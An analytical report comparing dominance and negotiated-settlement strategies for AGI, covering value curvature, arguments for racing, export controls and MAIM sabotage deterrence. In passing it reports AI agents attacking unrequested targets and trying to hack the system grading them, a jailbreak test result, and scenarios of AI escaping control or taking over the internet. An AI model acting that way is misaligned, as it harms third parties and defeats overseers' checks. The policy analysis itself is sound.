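# Dominance or negotiated settlement: how states might approach artificial general intelligence, and what each strategy assumes about value

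## The two strategies and the ideas needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that forecasts have shortened quickly. It notes that AI experts surveyed in 2023 saw an even chance that machines would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it already exists.

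A government that takes such forecasts seriously can try to reach AGI first and use its lead to settle the balance of power permanently. Or it can accept that others will share power over the technology and try to negotiate terms with them. The United States and China, which lead AI development, face this choice most directly. The same reasoning applies to any pair of rival powers, so an argument that persuades one government should also be considered from its rival's position.

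### Why AGI looks like a contest for lasting power

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has expressed a similar view, saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The idea of winning makes sense only if a lead can last, and most technological leads do not, because rivals copy, buy or steal what the leader has. The argument that a lead in AGI could last begins with the idea that AI could speed up AI research.

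*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical in which 10,000 copies of an AI each do world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Together they do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development fits into a year. A rival one year behind needs that year to reach the point where the leader's speed-up began, and meanwhile the leader has made ten years of ordinary progress. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still only twelve months behind on the calendar, but its systems are ten years of ordinary progress behind. How much this gap matters depends on what the leader can do while it lasts.

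AGI might give a state military superiority, of which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents while their nuclear deterrent still works, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralise the deterrent, perhaps through sensors that expose missile submarines or a missile defence that lets nothing through. Only the monopoly would put a nuclear-armed rival at the leader's mercy. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts anyone could get one. He thinks that countermeasures could defeat such weapons and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

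The leader might also become dominant through growth alone, without threatening anyone. Tom Davidson describes how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio. AGI would let a country turn output into more labour (AI systems and robots) and that labour into more output, so growth would accelerate. Davidson models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. On this curve the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. By the time the larger economy's output reaches infinity, an economy that began at half its size has only doubled. Physical limits would stop real growth well before then, but the leader could already be producing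 more than 99% of world output.

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as one large economy, so the leader must start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, although it and its allies together have more than half. Davidson is more troubled by copying, because rivals can adopt discoveries that the leader worked hard to make, and stopping them would require a large, well-coordinated state effort. Resources in space might make a lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, but he doubts that they would create a lead unless a modest one were enough to take nearly all of them.

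*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a modelling study for the research organisation RAND, similarly finds two possible outcomes. Even a modest lead can compound into extreme dominance if wide use of AI improves the systems and the earnings pay for more hardware, but the follower catches up if copying and slow investment weaken these feedback loops. In the model, runaway self-improvement by AI is sufficient for lasting dominance but not necessary. The model also makes the strong assumption that AGI systems work reliably and stay under control.

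A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose terms on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it more strictly in 2014, as "complete world domination", and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, follow him. The weaker definition fits the problem better, because a state that can dictate terms doesn't need to conquer anyone. Building AGI would not automatically bring such a lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, includes a warning that a state must still convert the technology into wealth, power and influence, and that it may fail to do so. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, so fewer competitors may be committed to the race than Americans suppose.

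### From hegemony to joint control

In a dominance strategy, a state tries to gain a decisive advantage before its rivals and keep it. In a settlement strategy, a state accepts shared power over AGI through deterrence, agreed limits or joint control. Most proposals lie between these two extremes, and a useful way to order them is by how much power the rival keeps in the final outcome.

Under total hegemony, the rival keeps only what the leader allows. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes one scenario in which a US national project wins a decisive advantage, shuts down competing AI projects and possibly forces other countries into an international regime under American leadership.

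A state may also want a lead for the bargaining power it brings. The AI company Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the gaps in export controls and stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It adds that this lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. The Chinese government would find it hard to distinguish such a policy from the start of a bid for hegemony, because both begin with the same chip controls. They differ in what the leader does later, and the leader cannot easily prove in advance what that will be.

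Mutual deterrence doesn't require a signed agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose relying on resilience instead and avoiding an all-out race.

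Agreed limits go further, because each side gives up something it could otherwise build. The strictest version is a global halt to dangerous AI development. A milder one is pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Joint control goes further still. An international consortium, or "CERN for AI", would develop the most advanced systems on behalf of its members. Hendrycks and colleagues class the consortium as a kind of monopoly, since a single project would hold the technology. It is nonetheless the opposite of hegemony in how much power each state keeps.

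Leaving AI to private companies under light regulation has no fixed place on this range because it does not determine how a state deals with its rival, although supporters often defend it as the way to keep China from winning. Governments also move along the range. CNAS notes that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

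### What a share of the future is worth

A state that races to build artificial general intelligence is gambling on getting nearly everything, while a state that negotiates a settlement gets a part. To choose, a state has to know how good that part is compared with the whole.

Suppose two sisters inherit an orchard of a hundred apple trees. They can split it evenly or toss a coin for all of it. One sister wants apples for her kitchen. Ten trees would nearly supply it, so fifty are about as good to her as a hundred. She prefers the split, because a toss could leave her with none. The other sister sells her apples at a fixed price, so fifty trees earn her half as much as a hundred. The split and a fair toss are worth the same to her on average, and she would prefer the toss if her odds of winning were even slightly better than half.

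The sisters differ in value curvature. For states choosing a strategy, this means how the value of a future changes as their own values control more of its resources. The seller has linear value, which rises in proportion to resources, so half the resources give half the value. Her sister has concave value, which rises more and more slowly, so half the resources give more than half the value. If value grew with the square root of the share, for instance, half the resources would give about 71% of the full value. The sister's value is also bounded, meaning that no amount of fruit can raise it above a certain level. Concave value need not be bounded, since a square root keeps rising without limit.

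The same difference becomes enormous over the long-term future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free, wonderfully happy lives at peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it. Many people would call that about as good as things could get. Humanity's descendants could in principle reach some 20 billion galaxies, however, and if value is linear in resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Someone who accepts linear value should therefore prefer a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this can seem fanatical, which is one reason to think that value has a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, two rival powers could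 divide the galaxies and each have almost everything it wanted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define comparisons such as "twice as good." The best feasible future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the other future for certain. Some moral views cannot rank every pair of prospects, so this definition does not work for them.

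Curvature concerns the amount of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw a further distinction, based on how many kinds of future come close to the best feasible one. On an easygoing view, a wide range do, while on a fussy view, very few do. They call a future mostly great if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. A view is fussy if, on that view, a mostly great future is very unlikely (below 1%, for example), assuming that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes.

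Linear views are fussy because a mostly great future would need most of the reachable resources and would need to put them to the right use. The best use of a galaxy probably yields far more value than almost any other. Bounded views can also be fussy. Suppose that goods and bads are scored separately and then added, that both have limits of the same size, and that a good society around a single star gets halfway to the limit on goods. If a civilisation across all 10²² reachable stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something terrible, it contains a star system's worth of evil. That is enough to get halfway to the limit on bads, so the total is at most half of what was possible, however good the rest is.

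A low ceiling gives an easygoing view only if one subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible because, if vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancelled out, adding one small utopia would turn a world no better than extinction into a mostly great one. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But their case relies heavily on which results seem strange, and linear value also has a strange result in the 1-in-100,000 gamble, so keeping an easygoing view is not an obvious mistake. The argument also does not show how many people hold fussy views.

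Curvature and fussiness can favor different strategies. A citizen whose value from good things levels off early seems likely to support a settlement. But if she also gives great weight to suffering, and expects the rival to permit a lot of it in its half of the world, having her own half may do little to make up for that suffering.

### Convergence and lock-in

Convergence is the degree to which people with different starting values would come to want the same future after reflection. If it were strong, and the winner of a race were willing to reflect, it would matter much less who won, because Washington and Beijing would end up pursuing the same future. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of reaching that future. They disagree, and warn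 against reading too much into the agreement that exists today, since two people who walk from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, becomes nearly impossible to reverse. Dictatorships have so far ended when the dictator died, lost the loyalty of his soldiers or fell to stronger neighbours. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and a regime with a decisive advantage would have no stronger neighbours. Lock-in makes losing worse, because the loser cannot wait for better times. It also makes winning early risky, since the victors might fix their present opinions in place before anyone had examined them. A settlement can create lock-in too. The first wave of expansion into space could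 claim nearly all the resources that humanity will ever have, and a treaty that divided them permanently would bind later generations to whatever its signatories happened to want.

### Whose values count

Phrases such as "what China wants" group together people who may value additional resources very differently. A leader's personal wants may level off early, since one person can use only so much. But a leader who prizes standing above every other ruler gets almost all of the value from controlling the last portion of the world and almost none from controlling half of it, so that leader's value curve is neither linear nor concave. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, regardless of humanity's. Davidson gives an example in which leaders and the public would want different things. A small group that seized power in the United States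 might try to outgrow the rest of the world, while many Americans would dislike shutting out fellow democracies and becoming poorer in the process.

Most citizens probably have concave value, which rises steeply with resources until people have safety and a decent life, then flattens. MacAskill (2025) observes in *Better Futures* that people care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about how well the distant future goes, both in their moral views and in their self-interest.

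If each further flourishing life counts as much as the one before, an impartial observer, who gives everyone's interests equal weight wherever they live, might have a nearly straight curve. Such an observer would value American control of the future only if Americans would do better things with that future than others would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the more demanding claim that a nation morally ought to race, which requires that its victory be much better for the world. Even an observer who prefers a gamble to a safe outcome may not want a government to take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that one can hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction and still think it wrong to choose that risk on other people's behalf.

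From here on, "a state's values" means the values of its citizens, because governments defend both strategies in their citizens' name. This is a simplification, since citizens disagree with one another. Leaders' own curves matter for predicting what a state will do, and the impartial observer's curve matters for judging what would be best for the world. This report judges each state's choice, China's as well as America's, by the values of its own citizens.

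## The case for winning outright

Two works from 2024 shaped most of the current arguments for racing to AGI. One was *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June. He extended recent trends to conclude that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's ability (GPT-2) to a bright high-school student's (GPT-4) in four years. The computing power that went into the best models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again, so he expected another jump of the same size in the next four years. Like Hendrycks and colleagues after him, he thought automated research might then fit a decade of progress into a year.

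Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would determine who holds military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had technology perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's, and it defeated a very large army in a ground war that lasted a hundred hours. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because so much technical progress would happen in that time.

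He also wanted a lead for safety. A country two years ahead can pause to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, but a lead of two months is too short for that. He had little hope for a treaty between evenly matched rivals, since each would fear that the other might abandon it and win within months.

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a gentler version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would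 become isolated, until even the worst adversaries would do better by giving up the competition. Amodei hoped that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, an "eternal 1991", referring to the moment when the Soviet Union had collapsed and democracy seemed to have won. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, took the argument to the incoming administration, writing in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* that it had a chance to establish a "historic advantage" for the free world.

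### How a lead in chips could become favourable terms

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) lays out this strategy as a series of linked claims that can be checked. The first concerns compute, the computing power that AI needs. Companies in the United States and allied countries make the best AI chips, and export controls keep many of these chips out of China. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

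More compute has produced better models for over a decade, so a compute gap this large should produce a wide gap in model quality. Yet Anthropic puts the American lead at "several months" or more, and it blames workarounds for the narrow margin. Some Chinese laboratories get smuggled chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Other laboratories train models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which export controls don't reach because US law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. Some also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which they collect through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

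Proponents also argue that a lead compounds. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, so the side with more chips also improves its algorithms faster. Automated research widens the gap further. Anthropic uses this reasoning to project an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, provided that Washington closes the workarounds. China would then match the abilities of 2028 American models only in 2029 or 2030.

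Anthropic's best example of what a country could do with those months is Claude Mythos Preview, its own model from April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks by itself. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects governments to deploy new military abilities, such as better coordination of drone swarms, within weeks, and AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. The leader would attract allies and customers, who would strengthen its lead. If democracies held that lead, they could get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

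The first steps in this argument have better support than the last. Production figures support the claim about compute, and Chinese AI executives themselves name the shortage of chips as a main constraint. But Anthropic doesn't show how eleven times the compute would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, or say what the favourable terms would be. It compares only two futures, a commanding American lead and a close race, and omits a third in which the rivals agree on limits while neither is far ahead. It also expects the contest to continue with no finish line. If that is right, the leader would have to keep defending its advantage to keep its bargaining power.

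Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the commercial AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Chinese developers compete with it by releasing cheap open models, which customers can run on their own servers. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that these models undercut the market for American AI services. Restrictions on Chinese laboratories would therefore protect Anthropic's sales as well as American security. However, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic in the Senate, noted that the company refuses to serve firms anywhere in the world that have majority owners in China, which presumably loses it some customers. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them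 false.

### Dominance as official policy

In January 2025, in his first week back in office, Trump signed an executive order that made dominance in AI official American policy. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which set out how to achieve it and described the country as in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a preamble that Computer Weekly quotes, Trump called it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

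The plan's route to dominance is mostly commercial. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and it deals at length with power grids, chip factories, permits and exports. According to the White House's *AI Action Plan* website, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. The government hopes to turn the American lead into an "enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from benefiting from American investment. This resembles Amodei's entente, except that the government asks its partners to adopt American technology, whereas Amodei wanted them to support democracy.

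In practice the government has not always put the lead first. It loosened export controls on AI chips in late 2025, as Lohn pointed out, even though the plan had promised to enforce them more strictly. Chip sales spread American hardware, which serves one part of the plan, but they also give Chinese laboratories the input Anthropic thinks they most lack.

Officials also value the lead as leverage. In May 2026, during talks in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also said the lead was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails at all. That is one official's reading of Chinese motives, and Beijing could also have its own reasons to worry about dangerous models.

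### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could soon move too fast for people to understand and control AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

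His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democracies agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile commentary). If American companies slow by more than that, he warns, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. In a passage quoted in Bauschard (2026), *The Race to What?*, he says those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, even if they escaped those risks, would "be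 in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones.

The lead therefore limits how long American companies can spend on testing and alignment. If they are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on this work before they must move as fast as the Chinese projects do. Anything that delays those projects gives them more time. This explains why Amodei, in his plan for a slowdown, also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In 2024, Aschenbrenner likewise wanted a lead large enough to spend part of it on safety.

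Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But a year or two is the entire lead over China that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, and several times the low end of its estimate of today's lead. Companies that used all of it would end up level with their Chinese competitors, which Anthropic considers the most dangerous situation for safety. The plan can avoid this only if export controls slow China a great deal or if China agrees to slow down too. Pursuing both is difficult because the controls give Beijing a reason to distrust an offer to slow down together.

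Others objected that Amodei had already conceded too much. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that Trump, a day after the essay appeared, worried about giving up the American edge over China and said winning would itself help address the risks. The next day he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, he also argued any slowdown would waste the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that a country can win in two ways, by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open model everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. Safety checks that let an owner withdraw a model don't suit open models, which anyone can download and change. China already leads in open models, and users downloaded one of them, Qwen, three billion times in six months.

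This objection is weaker for loss of control. Beating China would help with that danger only if the winner could control what it had built, and Trump did not explain how winning would give it that control. His government's policy was also less rigid than his posts. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and notes that a White House accord recommends embedded evaluators across the industry.

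In that second essay Amodei goes further on domestic regulation and keeps the same position on China. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits so that AI does not take over its own development completely. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to people who fear falling behind, which is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose. One, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify the location of advanced chips and alert the government when they detect diversion, as a sponsor explained at a congressional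 hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025).

### Three aims behind the word "winning"

People who want to win can mean at least three different things by it, and each requires a different lead.

A state that wants never to be dominated has to stay close enough to its rival, in the abilities that matter, that the rival cannot impose terms. It doesn't have to be ahead, and both rivals can achieve this at once. Even Bauschard, a critic of the race, accepts this aim. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, and he wants democracies to have enough capability to deter aggression.

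To bargain from strength, a state needs a lead, although a temporary one may be enough. Bessent's remark in Beijing fits this aim, and so does most of what Anthropic argues for. A state that bargains from strength still expects a settlement, but on terms that favour it. Two governments can't both have the overall lead, so if each insists on bargaining from strength, they will race.

Ruling alone requires a decisive and lasting advantage. Hardly anyone in the American debate explicitly calls for this, but the "unchallenged" dominance in Trump's preamble comes close. The entente would too if it fully succeeded, because its adversaries would have given up competing. In a 2025 submission on export rules, Anthropic itself wrote of "maintaining America's AI dominance".

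The danger of Chinese domination is a strong reason for the United States to keep up, but it doesn't by itself justify seeking a two-year lead. The best argument for such a lead is that nobody can measure one exactly, so a state that aims for parity might fall behind without noticing, and if progress in AI research compounds, it might never catch up. A margin of safety therefore seems prudent. But a Chinese official can reason the same way, and the two countries can't both have the margin. To justify having it themselves, Americans have to argue that their country would use its power better, and by the values of Chinese citizens that may not be true.

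### Whether the race defeats itself

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, replied to the entente within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a race between two countries would end with a system that neither controls, and the "winner" would lose along with everyone else. He compared joining such a race to suicide. He wanted governments to ban AGI until developers could show they could control it, and to compete instead over "tool AI", powerful systems for particular purposes such as medicine.

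One reply is that China would build AGI anyway. Tegmark thinks this misreads Beijing's incentives, because a government that expected AGI to escape its control would forbid its own companies to build it, with or without a treaty, just as it forbids other products that threaten its citizens. That seems right if the government is convinced of the danger, but one that is unsure might take the risk, particularly if it believes its rival will.

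A better reply, from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, is that a country with a comfortable lead can use it to solve alignment before going further. If alignment takes only a year or two, a leader who really spends the time on it could reach AGI safely, and Tegmark's objection would apply only to a reckless race. But if it takes ten years, no proposed lead would be long enough. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. By September 2026 Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark's view, accepting that AI might soon advance beyond its developers' ability to control it, but he still wanted democracies to reach AGI first.

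Tegmark's objection also applies to the fear of being dominated, because China could use AGI to dominate the United States only if China could control it. If nobody can control AGI, there is no Chinese domination to prevent, and building it first helps only if American systems would be safer than Chinese ones. Anthropic offers some evidence that they would be. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But such a test measures how well a model refuses to help criminals, and is weak evidence about whether it would escape its developers' control. The incident that alarmed Amodei happened at OpenAI, and he acknowledges similar, less severe ones at Anthropic.

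### What a Chinese lead would let China do

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, examines the case for winning as a debate judge might. He concludes that the harm of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei gets from "China leads in AI" to "China dominates democracies" without showing the steps between. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyber defence, robotics, factory automation or energy, and different countries may lead in each. To matter, an advantage has to be large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, work outside a test, and last beyond the next model release. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as AI.

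Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI might escape human control and his treatment of Chinese AI as an obedient instrument of the Chinese state. Amodei has a good answer, because the passage Bauschard quotes presents the two dangers as alternatives. Either the Chinese projects lose control of their AI, or they keep control and can use it against democracies. A critic can still point out that an American project faces the same two possibilities, and that the second would alarm Beijing just as much.

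Anthropic's paper from May supplies some of the missing steps, and the cyber example is the strongest of them. Bauschard himself says China would gain a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American infrastructure with a system that American defences couldn't detect, counter or recover from. Mythos Preview, a new model, helped uncover hundreds of flaws that attackers could have used, which shows how such a gap might open. Defenders can close the gap if they get the model in time, so much depends on how long the other side has to wait for such a model.

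His point about factories and supply chains can also count against his argument. China is strong in manufacturing and has expanded its electricity supply quickly. If power comes from combining AI with industry, a Chinese lead in AI would be more dangerous than its leaderboard position would indicate, because China could put its models to work in many factories. The United States might gain less from a lead of the same size.

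These replies make it reasonable for the United States to fear a large and lasting Chinese lead in particular abilities, especially cyberattack. They give it much less reason to fear a Chinese model that scores slightly higher for a few months, and they don't show that it needs an overwhelming lead of its own. Bauschard thinks seeking one could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. He cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. An overwhelming lead might deter aggression once the United States had it, as Anthropic expects, but China would see it coming months or years in advance, while it could still interfere.

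## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

If Beijing could see an American bid for dominance coming, it could try to stop it, and Washington could do the same to a Chinese bid. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from this possibility. Three Americans proposed it in March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if every power expects its rivals to sabotage any project that could bring dominance, none of them has much reason to start one.

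### Why rivals would interfere

Suppose Beijing learns that an American company is about to hand its research over to AI systems, which will design their own successors with little human oversight. If the Americans keep control of the result, they may be able to disarm China, and if they lose control, the AI may threaten everyone, including China. Beijing doesn't need to know which is more likely, because its survival is at stake either way. American promises to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't reassure it much, since nobody could enforce them afterwards. Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese laboratory. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that even allies would have cause for alarm, because an AI that escaped would endanger them too.

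States could act on this fear because AI projects are easy to damage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A company that tried to fix these weaknesses would fall behind its competitors.

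Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates MAIM's forecast from its recommendation. The forecast is that rivals will prevent any one country from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that governments should stabilize this standoff and rely on it as the safest path available. The forecast could be right and the recommendation still wrong, for example if the standoff would probably end in war.

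### The escalation ladder and the measures to steady it

Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps, from hidden interference with a project to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the physical attacks are meant as a last resort. Above these come threats against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to stop and shows it that the threat is serious. It also lets a state find out whether a mild measure works before trying a harsher one.

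Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep such a standoff from going wrong. Governments would discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for the public. They would limit how heavily they protect their own projects, so that rivals do not see the protection as the start of a bid for dominance. They would also open projects to some inspection, so that nobody has to rely on spies alone. The most basic version of MAIM needs no treaty, though Hendrycks and Khoja think more stable versions would include verification and enforcement.

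Deterrence is one of three parts of the paper's strategy. It works only against opponents with an AI project that can be sabotaged, and terrorist groups have no data centres to threaten. The second part is therefore nonproliferation, keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from such groups. The third is competitiveness, in which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. In principle the three are compatible, since rivals could compete hard over everything except the few projects that might bring dominance.

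In practice, deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness conflict in places. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr takes competitiveness to mean making sure that others don't reach superintelligence first, and a state with that aim is racing. Nonproliferation requires companies to guard their models closely, but deterrence requires projects that foreign spies can watch and foreign saboteurs can reach. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But if Chinese intelligence can get into a laboratory, criminals may be able to as well.

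### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Each side kept enough weapons safe to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Under MAD, a state threatened to destroy a whole society in response to an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens only a project and has to act before the project succeeds.

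Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They complain that critics judge a system of preemption by the standards of retaliation. That seems a fair answer to anyone who says that MAIM fails simply because it isn't MAD. But under MAIM, doubt pushes a government towards attacking. If it is unsure whether its rival is close to superintelligence, it may lose its only chance by waiting, whereas a government that is unsure whether missiles are coming can wait because its own weapons will survive.

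Another difference is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress in AI is mostly hidden, and so is much of the sabotage. A failed training run could be the work of an enemy or an ordinary mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur, because a state is discouraged by the expectation that its project will fail. They are right about that, but a government that can't tell who wrecked its project doesn't know whom to negotiate with and may blame the wrong country.

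The damage from sabotage is also temporary, unlike the destruction of a city, because developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have. A state that relies on sabotage would have to keep repeating it. However, Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold only for some years, rather than for decades as MAD has, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

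### Knowing when a rival has gone too far

To sabotage the right project at the right time, a state has to know what its rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that it often won't. Spies can count chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model built with far less money and hardware than the best American models.

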